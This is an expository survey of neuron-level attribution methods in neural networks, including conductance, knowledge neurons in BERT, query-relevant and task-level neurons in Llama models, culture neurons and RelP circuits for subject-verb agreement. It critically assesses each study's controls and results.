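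The test is indirect, however. The new classifier reads the filters' activations, so a filter can do well by detecting the class even if the original network makes little use of it. Leino and colleagues tested a network directly, keeping only some of the 4,096 neurons in one layer of VGG16, another image classifier, and checking whether it still recognised a given class. It could match its original performance with as few as 1% of the neurons when they were chosen by influence, but needed at least half when they were chosen by average activation. With about 1% chosen by activation, it recognised none of the images of that class. For chainsaws, the best selection by influence raised the share of images recognised from 14% to 71%, while the best selection by activation reached 21%.

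Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, later tested conductance by removing neurons from ResNet-152. They ranked neurons by their average conductance over the training images and silenced them in order. In a convolutional layer, removing the highest-scoring neurons first quickly destroyed accuracy, while removing the lowest-scoring first preserved it better than removing neurons in random order. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference, perhaps because a classifier with 1,000 labels spreads importance evenly across the neurons there. When they averaged over pictures of lemons only, removing the top neurons from either layer made the network worse at recognizing lemons.

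### Describing what a filter contributes

Because conductance can be split by input, it also shows which part of an image or sentence a filter's contribution comes from. In the Inception network, one filter contributed to several labels through patches of glare, and another through red areas. A filter that was important for classifying meerkats also contributed to classifying pictures of titi monkeys, apparently through the eyes.

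In the sentiment model, almost every filter contributed to either positive or negative judgements, but not both. Dhamdhere and colleagues also looked for filters that handle negation. They found three with high conductance for "this is not good" that drew mainly on the words "not good", then ran about 4,000 sentences through the model to find others with high conductance for those filters. These included negations, but also phrases that tone down a judgement and some errors. A different set of filters responded to "not bad", and these were more consistent, with high conductance on sentences containing "never boring" or "never fails".

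They conclude that the network "does understand negations" and has filters dedicated to them. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that some filters contribute to the output mostly when a sentence contains a negative word. To show that these filters reverse the meaning of "good", one would have to compare sentences with and without "not" and check that ablating the filters removes the difference.

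### What a correct total leaves open

The sum property fixes the total credit but not how to divide it among neurons. Suppose the output is min(h₁, h₂), and h₁ rises steadily from 0 to 1 while h₂ rises steadily from 0 to 3. Because h₁ is smaller all along the path, it receives all the credit and h₂ receives none. Yet setting either neuron to zero would remove the entire output, so a neuron with zero conductance can be indispensable. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this function and note that a rival method from the economics of cost sharing gives each variable half the credit. They call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

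The division of credit also depends on the path. In an example from Dhamdhere and colleagues' 2019 version, the output is the product of two inputs, each of which feeds a separate neuron, and one of the neurons squares its input. Integrated gradients gives each input half the credit, and conductance passes these halves on to the neurons. A common shortcut is to use a straight line between the neurons' baseline and final activations, which divides the credit into one third and two thirds. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that other methods can also meet the short list of requirements, including the sum property, that Sundararajan and colleagues had argued only path-based methods meet. They also showed that the claim is true if one more requirement is added.

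The sum also does not predict what happens when one removes only part of a layer. Shrikumar and colleagues silenced a tenth of the neurons in a layer of a network that reads handwritten digits and compared the change in the output with the total of those neurons' scores. Conductance was no more accurate than the activation difference times a single gradient. DeepLIFT, an older method that passes activation differences backwards through the network, had an error 8% lower in the first layer and 43% lower in the second. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that the single gradient may do worse elsewhere because of saturation.

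The choice of baseline also causes problems. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a black baseline gives no credit to black pixels, even in a picture of a blackbird. Some researchers average over several baselines, such as a black and a white image, but they still have to choose which ones. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that researchers should report them with every result.

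A conductance score is also tied to one prediction, not to an ability. It measures how much a neuron contributes to the difference between the "cheeseburger" logit for this photograph and for a black image, and that difference includes the effects of colour, background and everything else in the picture. Averaging over a class reduces only the effects of features that vary within it. Leino and colleagues came closer to isolating an ability when they explained the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible". The most influential filter then responded to the car's roof, although their photographs were not minimal pairs.

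Conductance also requires a backward pass at every step along the path. In Shrikumar and colleagues' test, ten steps took 564 seconds, while DeepLIFT took 15, although they thought better batching would narrow the gap. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes how researchers adapted the method to find neurons behind factual answers in transformers, but says it takes a lot of computation for models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. It remains practical for small models, and *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) applies it to models that rank search results. Later methods for large models still multiply a change in activation by a gradient. One of them, RelP, also keeps the sum property and needs only one backward pass. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply it to neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are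 Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

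## Factual questions: from fill-in-the-blank sentences to multiple choice

Factual questions make convenient designed tasks, because researchers know the right answer and the model has to answer from its training rather than from the prompt. Since 2021 several teams have scored neurons on such questions, mostly with variants of integrated gradients. The scoring methods have changed less than the tasks. Early tasks produced high scores for neurons that had little to do with the facts, and later tasks are designed to exclude those neurons.

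### Knowledge neurons in BERT

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. The study used 27,738 facts, each with a subject, a relation and a one-word answer, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin. The facts came from ParaRel, a dataset that words each relation in about nine ways on average. Each input was a sentence with the answer left blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and the task metric was the probability BERT assigned to the correct word.

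They scored every MLP neuron at the position of the blank. Write P(w) for the probability of the correct word when the neuron's activation is w, and a for its actual activation. The score is

a × average over α from 0 to 1 of P′(αa).

This equals P(a) − P(0), the exact effect of setting that one neuron to zero. But BERT has 36,864 MLP neurons. Moving each one separately, with 20 points on the path and nine wordings, would take about 6.6 million gradients per fact. The search took only 13.3 seconds, so the program presumably moved many neurons along the path together. If so, the scores divide the neurons' joint effect among them and only approximate what each neuron does alone.

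A neuron may score high on one sentence because it handles the sentence's grammar or one of its words. To remove such neurons, Dai and colleagues compared paraphrases of each fact. For each wording, they selected the neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score, then kept only those selected in at least 70% of the fact's wordings. They adjusted the 70% threshold for each relation until its facts had an average of two to five neurons each. They called the remaining neurons knowledge neurons, and most of them were in the last layers.

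For comparison, they repeated the selection with each neuron's activation in place of its score.

| | Chosen by attribution score | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct word's probability when silenced | −29.03% | −1.47% |
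| Change when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Average activation on web text with subject and answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation on web text with the subject only | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Average activation on random text | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The changes are relative, so a drop of 29% would take a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43. That is a large effect for four neurons, and selecting neurons by activation would have missed them, since their activations are modest even on sentences about the fact. However, the comparison uses a weak baseline. The neurons in the right-hand column have high activations on any text, like neuron C in the invented example, so a method based on selective activation would also have excluded them.

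Dai and colleagues also tried to edit facts by changing the vector that each knowledge neuron adds. They subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became BERT's first choice for 34.4% of facts, and for none when they edited random neurons. To erase a whole relation, they set the vectors of its 20 most frequent knowledge neurons to zero. For places of birth, this roughly doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, while perplexity on other relations rose by only 1.1%. Erasing places of work raised perplexity by 141% on that relation and by 10% on others.

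### The same search applied to grammar

The name "knowledge neurons" suggests that these neurons store facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, tested this by running the same search on grammar. They took minimal pairs from BLiMP, a collection of English sentences for testing grammar, and had BERT fill in the determiner. In "Carl cures those horses", for example, "those" is right and "that" is wrong. They put each of 283 determiner-noun combinations into 1,000 different sentences, which replaced the paraphrases.

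The search found one neuron for singular determiners and another for plural ones. The plural neuron qualified for every combination with "these" or "those", while the singular neuron qualified for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". Neither qualified for combinations of the opposite number. Silencing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of plural words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several", and raised the probability of most singular ones.

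By the original study's standards, BERT stores grammatical number in two neurons. They lie in the same late layers as the neurons for facts. The number of neurons reveals little about how concentrated an ability is, because the search adjusts its threshold until only a handful remain. Niu and colleagues therefore added a measure without a threshold, which compares the whole pattern of scores from one prompt to the next. Grammar and facts fell within the same range on this measure too.

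But the neurons' effects do not match the rule of grammar exactly. Silencing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, because the word appears more often before plurals, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons capture which words tend to occur together, and prefer the term "token expression patterns" to "knowledge".

They also point out that the edits rarely changed an answer. Across four sets of determiner sentences, silencing the number neurons cut BERT's accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

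ROME, a stronger editing method that Meng and colleagues developed, rewrites the weights of an MLP layer. It changed GPT-2 XL's answers on the edited prompts at least 96% of the time, but the changes did not always carry over to related prompts. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

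### What survives of knowledge neurons

Some of these objections are weaker than they look. The rate of changed answers misses partial contributions, as does Huang and colleagues' test on single neurons, and BERT got nearly all of the determiner sentences right to begin with, so a low rate doesn't show that the neurons contribute little. The failures of ROME concern a method that edits weights, not attribution scores. A model might also store "the capital of Canada" and "the capital city Ottawa" as separate associations, so that an edit to one would not carry over to the other. The grammar result is not evidence against the scores, because Niu and colleagues found a neuron that promotes plural determiners, and silencing it made plural determiners less likely.

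The claim about storage is less well supported. If silencing a neuron lowers the probability of "Dublin", the neuron helps produce the answer, but the fact may be stored elsewhere. A neuron in a late layer could be passing on what earlier layers retrieved, or it could raise the probability of "Dublin" in any sentence about Ireland. Comparing paraphrases can't rule out either possibility, because they all have the same subject and answer. It would help to compare questions that have the same answer but involve different relations, such as a question about Ireland's capital and one about the birthplace of someone born in Dublin.

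The activation test is also inconclusive. Dai and colleagues hid the answer in texts that contained both subject and answer, but hid a random word in texts that contained only the subject. The two groups therefore differ in the word that BERT had to predict as well as in whether they express the fact. A few examples do suggest that the relation itself affects activation. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 on a sentence calling Dublin the country's capital and largest city, and 1.27 on one calling it an iconic destination, with "Dublin" hidden in both.

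A few neurons contribute measurably to a particular answer across different wordings, and ranking neurons by activation misses them. It is fair to describe such a neuron as contributing to the answer "Dublin" in sentences about Ireland's capital, but the evidence does not show that it stores the capital of Ireland.

### Option letters in place of words

Fill-in-the-blank tasks also limit researchers to questions with one-word answers. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, avoided this limit by using multiple choice. The model is given a question with four options, such as "make glucose" and "produce ATP", and replies with only a letter. The task metric is therefore the probability of one token, however long the right answer is. Chen and colleagues used three prompt templates for each question and shuffled the options,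 so that a neuron that promotes one particular letter would not score highly every time.

Chen and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta with about 350,000 MLP neurons. In models like this, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one from a linear step and one from a gate. The researchers varied the first number from zero to its actual value and kept the second fixed. This scales the whole activation, so the score has the same form as in BERT. They then added each neuron's scores from the three templates and divided the sum by the total for all neurons, so that different questions could be compared.

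The new format has a flaw of its own. Every question now requires the model to read a list of options and produce a letter, and neurons that help with this will score well whatever the question is about. Chen and colleagues dealt with them in two steps. They multiplied each neuron's score by a weight,

log(number of questions / (number of questions on which the neuron scores highly + 1)),

where scoring highly means reaching 20% of the question's top score. Search engines play down common words in much the same way. With 552 questions, a neuron that scores highly on 5 of them gets 6.5 times the weight of one that scores highly on 275, and a neuron that scores highly on all of them gets a weight of almost exactly zero.

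They also removed "common neurons", which scored highly on more than 30% of the questions. Most of these were near the end of the model. A projection like VocabProj showed that one common neuron promoted words like "in" and "and", another promoted the names of months, and others promoted the letters "B" and "C". After both steps, about 13 to 15 neurons per question remained.

To test the neurons, Chen and colleagues doubled or silenced them and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed, both on the question itself and on random questions from other fields. The table gives the first change divided by the second, so 1 means that the neurons matter no more to their own question than to the others. The school questions cover six subjects from the MMLU benchmark, and the language questions cover simple facts in six languages.

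| How neurons were chosen | School, doubled | School, silenced | Language, doubled | Language, silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| By activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Knowledge-neuron method | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Full method without the weights | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Full method with common neurons left in | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Full method | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

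The third row shows how much the controls matter. On school questions, the older method chose neurons that affected other subjects just as much, as expected if it had mostly found neurons for handling multiple choice. The ratios for language are less impressive than they look, because a ratio becomes very large when the change on other questions is close to zero. A neuron for reading Japanese would also pass this test without contributing to any particular fact.

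Altering the neurons also sometimes changed the model's choice. Doubling their activations turned right answers into wrong ones or the reverse on 12.6% of the school questions, and silencing them did so on 18.2%. The figures were 1.4% and 3.8% for neurons chosen by the knowledge-neuron method, and 0.1% or less for neurons chosen by activation.

Chen and colleagues also grouped each subject's neurons and tried to predict the answers to new questions from the activity of these neurons alone. The predictions were correct for 96% of questions in biology, 67% in chemistry and 89% in geography, compared with 96%, 71% and 89% for the model itself. They report results for only these three subjects. As with the image filters, accurate predictions don't show that the model relies on these neurons.

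### Neurons that raise every option

Multiple choice created another problem, which Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*. The probability of the right letter depends on the model's whole vocabulary, not just on the other options. Suppose a model gives 8% to the right letter, 8% to the three wrong letters together and the rest to other tokens. A neuron that doubled the probability of all four letters would raise the right one to 16% and get a high score, but it wouldn't help the model choose among them.

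Li and colleagues showed that this happens in practice, using 300 questions that ask what a name in a sentence refers to, such as a person, a place or an organisation. They chose neurons by the probability of the right letter, as Chen and colleagues had done. Doubling these neurons raised the probability of the right option by 139% on average, but also raised that of the wrong options by 106%. Silencing them made all four options less likely on 272 of the 300 questions. The lost probability can only have gone to tokens other than the four letters, so many of these neurons seem to help the model answer with a letter at all. However, Li and colleagues combined scores across questions differently, so the version they tested may have lacked the weights and the filter that Chen and colleagues designed to remove such neurons.

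Their own method, NeuronLLM, explains the right letter's share of the probability among the four options. If z is the logit of each letter and C is right, the metric is

exp(z_C) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)).

Like a logit difference, this stays the same when all four logits rise by the same amount. With neurons chosen this way, an intervention meant to make the right answer less likely cut its probability by 53% and made the wrong options far more likely. All four options fell together on only 47 questions.

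The method also deals with lucky answers. A model that knows nothing will pick the right letter a quarter of the time, and scores from such a question explain a guess. Li and colleagues turn each question into three versions with the options in a different order and add up each neuron's scores. A neuron that simply favours "B" gains when the right answer is B and loses when it is not. The control is imperfect, since three versions can't put the right answer in all four positions. Their test of whether a model understands a question, which requires two right answers out of three, also lets many guesses through. If the guesses are independent, the chance of passing is

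3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ ≈ 15.6%,

compared with 25% for one question and 1.6% if they had required all three.

### Neurons that work against the answer

Earlier searches kept only the neurons with the highest scores. A neuron can also have a strongly negative score, which means its activation makes the right answer less likely. Li and colleagues call these neurons bad and the high-scoring ones good. They drop any neuron that is good on one example and bad on another, then take the 100 best and the 100 worst for each task. They double the activations of the good neurons and silence the bad neurons to improve performance, and do the opposite to reduce it.

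The researchers found the neurons from just five examples per task and tested them on 100 others. The tasks were sorting names into types, splitting sentences into phrases, judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering commonsense questions. For each task, LLaMA 2-7B had originally answered half of the test questions correctly, so its accuracy could rise or fall. The table shows the average relative change in accuracy when the researchers changed 100 neurons to try to lower it and when they changed 100 to try to raise it.

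| Neurons changed | LLaMA 2-7B, lower / raise | Baichuan 2-7B, lower / raise | LLaMA 2-13B, lower / raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronLLM, good and bad | 51.4% / 16.7% | 54.2% / 22.8% | 33.0% / 9.2% |
| NeuronLLM, good only | 42.1% / 14.3% | 46.0% / 19.3% | 22.8% / 7.9% |
| Query-relevant score | 30.3% / 6.8% | 18.7% / wrong direction | 4.0% / 5.9% |
| Knowledge-neuron method | 12.8% / 6.0% | 23.7% / 3.8% | 5.4% / 5.8% |
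| Activation | wrong direction / 0.0% | 0.4% / wrong direction | 0.2% / 0.8% |

LLaMA 2-7B initially had 60% accuracy on the name task. Li and colleagues could lower its accuracy to about 28%, close to chance, or raise it to about 75%.

The top row makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Li and colleagues tried mixtures of good and bad neurons in steps of 10%, from all good to all bad, and reported the best result on the test questions. A mixture chosen that way will rarely do worse than good neurons alone. The second row is a fairer comparison with the other methods because it involves no choice of mixture, and the new score is still well ahead there. Bad neurons alone also had large effects. In LLaMA 2-7B, silencing them raised accuracy by 10.8%, and doubling them lowered it by 44.6%. A description of what a neuron contributes should therefore include the answers it works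 against.

"Bad" describes a neuron's role in one task, though. When Li and colleagues improved performance on the sentiment task by changing that task's good and bad neurons, accuracy on the commonsense questions fell by 11.8%.

NeuronLLM has no equivalent of the filter for common neurons, and all four tasks use the same format. Changing 100 neurons selected for more than one task lowered accuracy by an average of 38.5% in LLaMA 2-7B and 53.0% in Baichuan 2-7B, almost as much as changing the neurons chosen for each task. Li and colleagues interpret these neurons as supporting abilities that the tasks share. Some of those abilities may be ones that only a multiple-choice test requires, such as matching an option to its letter.

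### Cultural knowledge with the question removed

Yamamoto and colleagues looked for neurons that contribute to cultural knowledge in six language models, using multiple-choice questions from BLEnD, a benchmark about everyday life in 16 countries. One question asks for a common snack for preschool children in the UK and offers cookie, egg, fruit and jelly. They scored each neuron by its activation times its gradient, taken at the token where this product is highest, so a neuron that helps at one token and does harm at another gets full credit for the help. When adding up scores, they weighted each question by the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so questions that the model can't answer count for little.

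Two controls narrow the selection:

- They score every neuron again on the same prompts without the question, leaving only the instructions and the options, and subtract the result. A neuron that mainly helps with the format should score about the same both times.
- They remove neurons that score in the top 1% on short reading exercises about countries. One exercise describes a man who applies for internships in two countries and hears back from one, and asks where he went. The model has to keep track of a country's name but needs no knowledge of its culture.

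The final set contains less than 1% of the units Yamamoto and colleagues examined, including some in attention layers, and most of the set lies in the MLP layers of roughly the first half of the model. To check that the neurons mattered beyond the questions used to select them, they selected neurons using questions on food, sport and working life and tested them on education, family and holidays. The table shows accuracy for two of the models before and after suppressing the selected neurons or the same number of random ones. The first three benchmarks are cultural and the others are general.

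| Benchmark | Guessing | Gemma 3 12B: before | Selected | Random | Llama 3.1 8B: before | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD, new topics | 25.0 | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 |
| CulturalBench (knowledge) | 25.0 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 77.3 | 70.5 | 36.9 | 67.3 |
| NormAd (etiquette) | 33.3 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 47.7 | 37.7 | 43.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |
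| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 50.0 | 75.4 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 64.4 | 48.6 | 55.8 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 50.0 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 73.9 | 69.4 | 70.5 |

In Gemma, the damage is mostly to cultural knowledge. Yamamoto and colleagues attribute the small loss on CommonsenseQA to some cultural questions in the test, such as one about the island country where ferrets are popular. Four of the other models show broadly the same pattern, although Microsoft's phi-4 lost ten points on CommonsenseQA. Llama, the exception, lost 25 points on CommonsenseQA and fell to the level of guessing on QNLI, so its selected neurons clearly contribute to a good deal besides cultural knowledge.

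Damage to the models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions can't explain the results. With the neurons suppressed, all six models still got nearly all the reading exercises right, and those also have four options. Accuracy also fell on questions with short written answers, including ones in other languages. Together, these checks are stronger evidence that the neurons contribute to cultural knowledge than a drop on BLEnD alone would be.

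They also searched for neurons tied to single countries. They kept a neuron for a country only if its score for that country was at least half a standard deviation above its average across all 16. In nearly every model, suppressing the neurons for Mexico hurt performance most on questions about Mexico, and questions about Spain were usually among the next most affected.

Yamamoto and colleagues also tested CAPE, an activation-based method by Namazifard and Galke for selecting neurons that activate more often on text about one culture. Suppressing these neurons had almost no effect on the benchmarks. The comparison is inconclusive because Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce the original CAPE results, which were based on how well a model predicts text rather than how well it answers questions.

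Even after these controls, "culture neuron" is a loose description. The unit with the highest overall score in Gemma, which is in an attention layer, contributed positively on only 29% of the questions the model answered with confidence, and the strongest of these contributions were spread over many countries and topics. The top unit for Iran had a positive score on 38% of the Iranian questions. Yamamoto and colleagues take this to mean that such units encode particular pieces of knowledge rather than generally signaling that a question is about culture. A unit's total score over thousands of questions can show that it is important for a subject, but describing what it contributes requires its scores on individual questions.

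## Subject-verb agreement: finding the neurons that decide the verb

Subject-verb agreement is a much narrower task than answering questions about everyday life in another country. Those questions can draw on many separate pieces of knowledge, which makes it hard to describe what one neuron contributes. The choice between "is" and "are" depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural. Arora and colleagues used this task to find out how few neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are enough to choose the verb. The studies of factual questions changed only a small set of neurons. Arora and colleagues did this too, but they also kept a few neurons and ablated all the others, which is a harder test to pass.

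### The sentences and the metric

The benchmark comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024). It has four templates, and every sentence is paired with one that needs the other form of the verb.

| Template | Original sentence → verb | Altered sentence → verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
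| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

The last two templates put another noun between the subject and its verb. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "do" after "The athlete that the managers like", because "managers" is plural.

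For each template, Arora and colleagues scored the neurons on 300 pairs and tested the neurons they selected on 40 new pairs. The task metric is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect form.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit here is the set of k neurons with the highest scores, and the researchers varied k to see how small the circuit could be. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so a circuit of 200 may contain fewer than 200 different neurons.

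To ablate a neuron, they replaced its activation with its average over the dataset. Write m(M) for the average metric of the full model, m(C) for its value when only the circuit keeps its real activations, m(M∖C) for its value when only the circuit is ablated, and m(∅) for its value when every unit is ablated. The two measures are

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

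Faithfulness is the share of the model's logit difference between the right and wrong verbs that the circuit produces by itself, ideally 1. Completeness is the share that remains without the circuit, ideally 0, so a lower figure is better despite the name. Suppose the difference is 4.0 in the full model and 0 when every unit is ablated. If it is 3.6 with the circuit alone and 0.4 with the other neurons alone, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

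A circuit can score well on faithfulness but badly on completeness, or the reverse. If two groups of neurons can each produce the full preference, a circuit with only one of them has an ideal faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, rather than the ideal 0, because the other group still produces the preference when the circuit is ablated. If the preference depends on both groups, a circuit with only one has a completeness of 0, but its faithfulness is 0 too.

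Even a circuit that scores perfectly on both measures does only part of the computation. Because the baseline is an average, the circuit only has to choose between two forms of a verb, not establish that a verb comes next. The ablation also applies only to the kind of unit under study, so in a test of MLP neurons the attention layers keep running, and the model needs them to move the subject's number to the end of the sentence.

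### Why neurons looked like poor units

Marks and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Fewer than 100 features explained most of its performance on agreement, but it took around 1,500 neurons to explain half. This seemed to confirm that neurons were the wrong units for describing circuits.

Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single component of a vector inside the model, whether or not it came directly from a nonlinear function. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons had measured MLP layers at their output, after the down-projection. In Llama 3.1 8B, the down-projection mixes each layer's 14,336 neurons into an output vector with 4,096 components. If a single neuron encoded whether the subject was singular or plural, its effect would be spread across thousands of output components, and a circuit would need a large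 share of them to preserve that effect.

Arora and colleagues suggest another reason to measure before the down-projection. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages training to align useful signals with individual neurons. No similar pressure applies to the individual components of the output, since later layers could use a rotated version of the output equally well.

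When components were scored with integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output components with similar faithfulness and completeness. The neurons' scores were more spread out, with more extreme values, so fewer neurons were needed to reach the same total. High-scoring neurons also occurred throughout the model, whereas high-scoring output components were concentrated in the last two layers.

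### How RelP computes a score

Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features until Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with RelP. They developed the method at about the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, who derived it from an older technique for tracing an output back to the parts of the input. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the sentence as usual and save all the activations.
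2. Write each nonlinear step as its input times a multiplier, and freeze the multiplier at the value it has on this sentence.
3. Compute the gradient of the task metric in one backward pass, treating the frozen multipliers as constants.
4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its activation and its baseline.

RelP freezes part of three kinds of operation in Llama. Normalisation layers divide a vector by its overall size, and RelP freezes the size. Attention layers add up information from earlier tokens with weights that depend on the text, and RelP freezes the weights. Each MLP layer applies the nonlinear function SiLU(x) = x × σ(x), where σ(x) is between 0 and 1, and RelP freezes σ(x).

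SiLU shows why freezing helps. Its minimum is at about x = −1.28, where its output is −0.28 but its slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient gives everything that feeds into it no credit for that output. Freezing the multiplier at σ(−1.28) ≈ 0.22 recovers the full −0.28, because −1.28 × 0.22 ≈ −0.28. Integrated gradients solves the same problem by averaging gradients over many points, which took ten backward passes in these experiments.

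One more correction, called the half rule, deals with the fact that a Llama neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a linear step. With SiLU's multiplier s frozen, the activation is

h = s × g × u,

where g and u are both linear in the layer's input. Doubling the input doubles both, so h becomes four times as large. For such a function, the input times the gradient comes to 2h instead of h. If g = 2x and u = 3x, with s = 1 and x = 1, then h is 6 but the gradient is 12. The half rule divides the gradient by two at this multiplication. Without it, credit would double every time it passed back through an MLP layer, and a path through three layers would get eight times its proper share.

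With these rules, the total score stays the same from layer to layer, so RelP has the sum property without averaging over a path. Arora and colleagues prove this for a zero baseline. With a minimal pair, the multipliers come from the original sentence alone, so the scores may not add up exactly to the difference between the two sentences.

RelP freezes the attention weights, so it doesn't count a neuron's effect on them. For example, it misses this contribution from a neuron that helps the model attend to "secretaries" rather than "cars". The omission probably matters little here, because the sentences in a pair have the same structure and the average activations can still direct attention to the right place. It could matter more for a task that depends on finding the right word in a long text.

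Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with real activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences about who gives an object to whom. For MLP layer outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the real effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention layers. The researchers added up the scores of each layer's components before comparing them, so the test does not show how accurate RelP is for single neurons.

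### What the 200 neurons do

With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates. Circuits of SAE features needed roughly as many units. A five-token sentence has about 2.3 million neuron-token combinations, so the circuit contains fewer than one in 10,000 of them. The researchers froze multipliers only to compute the scores and ran the final tests on the unmodified model, so errors in the approximation could not inflate the result.

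The connections are less sparse. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, used RelP to estimate how much of each neuron's contribution came from each earlier one, and kept only the strongest connections. They needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness, which is far too many to read as a diagram.

This experiment used integrated gradients to select a circuit of 500 units that contribute to the choice of verb after phrases like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the preposition, the important neurons were mostly in the middle layers and tracked whether the subject was singular or plural. At the last word before the verb, they were in the final layers and tracked the form of the upcoming verb.

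The automatic labels from Choi and colleagues often missed grammatical number. A neuron in layer 17 had the second-highest score at the subject. Its label for positive activations mentions words for "qualities or categories", but when Arora and colleagues read the top excerpts, they found plural nouns in several languages. The neuron with the highest score at the subject has a label about "podem", Portuguese for "they can". Its excerpts with positive activations contain plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese, and those with strongly negative activations contain plural subjects in English, such as "they". Both labels describe something else that the excerpts have in common. A reader who knows that a neuron contributes to agreement has a reason to look for number in its excerpts, but could also find it where it is only incidental. These readings would be more convincing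 if someone had made them without knowing the task.

### Working without minimal pairs

Minimal pairs are much harder to find for many other behaviours than for agreement, so Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment using only the original sentences to score the neurons. Without a second sentence for comparison, they used a baseline of zero, so the RelP score became the activation times the gradient computed with frozen multipliers.

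Neurons still gave considerably smaller circuits than MLP outputs, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. Both results held whether the researchers set the remaining neurons to their average values or to zero.

This lets researchers score neurons on unpaired text, but the experiment removes only part of the contrast. The metric still subtracts the logit of the wrong verb, so the researchers had to know the wrong answer. The subtraction also reduces the main weakness of a zero baseline, because a constant push towards one verb, like neuron C's in the invented example, largely cancels out in a dataset with both singular and plural subjects.

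Behaviours without a known wrong answer lack this protection. In a separate experiment on questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues explained the sum of the five highest logits, again with a zero baseline, and had to remove 12 neurons from the circuit by hand because they were active at many tokens in every dataset examined. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list free-form text and inputs without a known counterpart as open problems for RelP. The unpaired agreement result is encouraging, but the sentences it used would have been easy to pair.

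### The dispute over units

One argument for SAE features is that neurons can be polysemantic, so a list of 200 of them may be short and still explain little. Human raters in Marks and colleagues' study found SAE features significantly easier to interpret than neurons. Features also did better on completeness, since ablating only a few of them removed Pythia-70M's ability to choose the verb, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

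Arora and colleagues reply that the difference in circuit size came from measuring neurons in the wrong place and scoring them with a weaker method. The measurement location seems to have mattered more. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied RelP to Pythia-70M in Marks and colleagues' setup and still needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of the performance.

They also object to SAE features because an SAE only approximates the activations it replaces. In Marks and colleagues' SAEs, the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance, and removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Circuits of SAE features usually include the error as a separate unit, though nobody can say what it represents. Arora and colleagues allowed this in their comparison too, which gave the SAEs an advantage, since one error unit can hold a lot of information. Neurons have no such error because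 they are part of the model.

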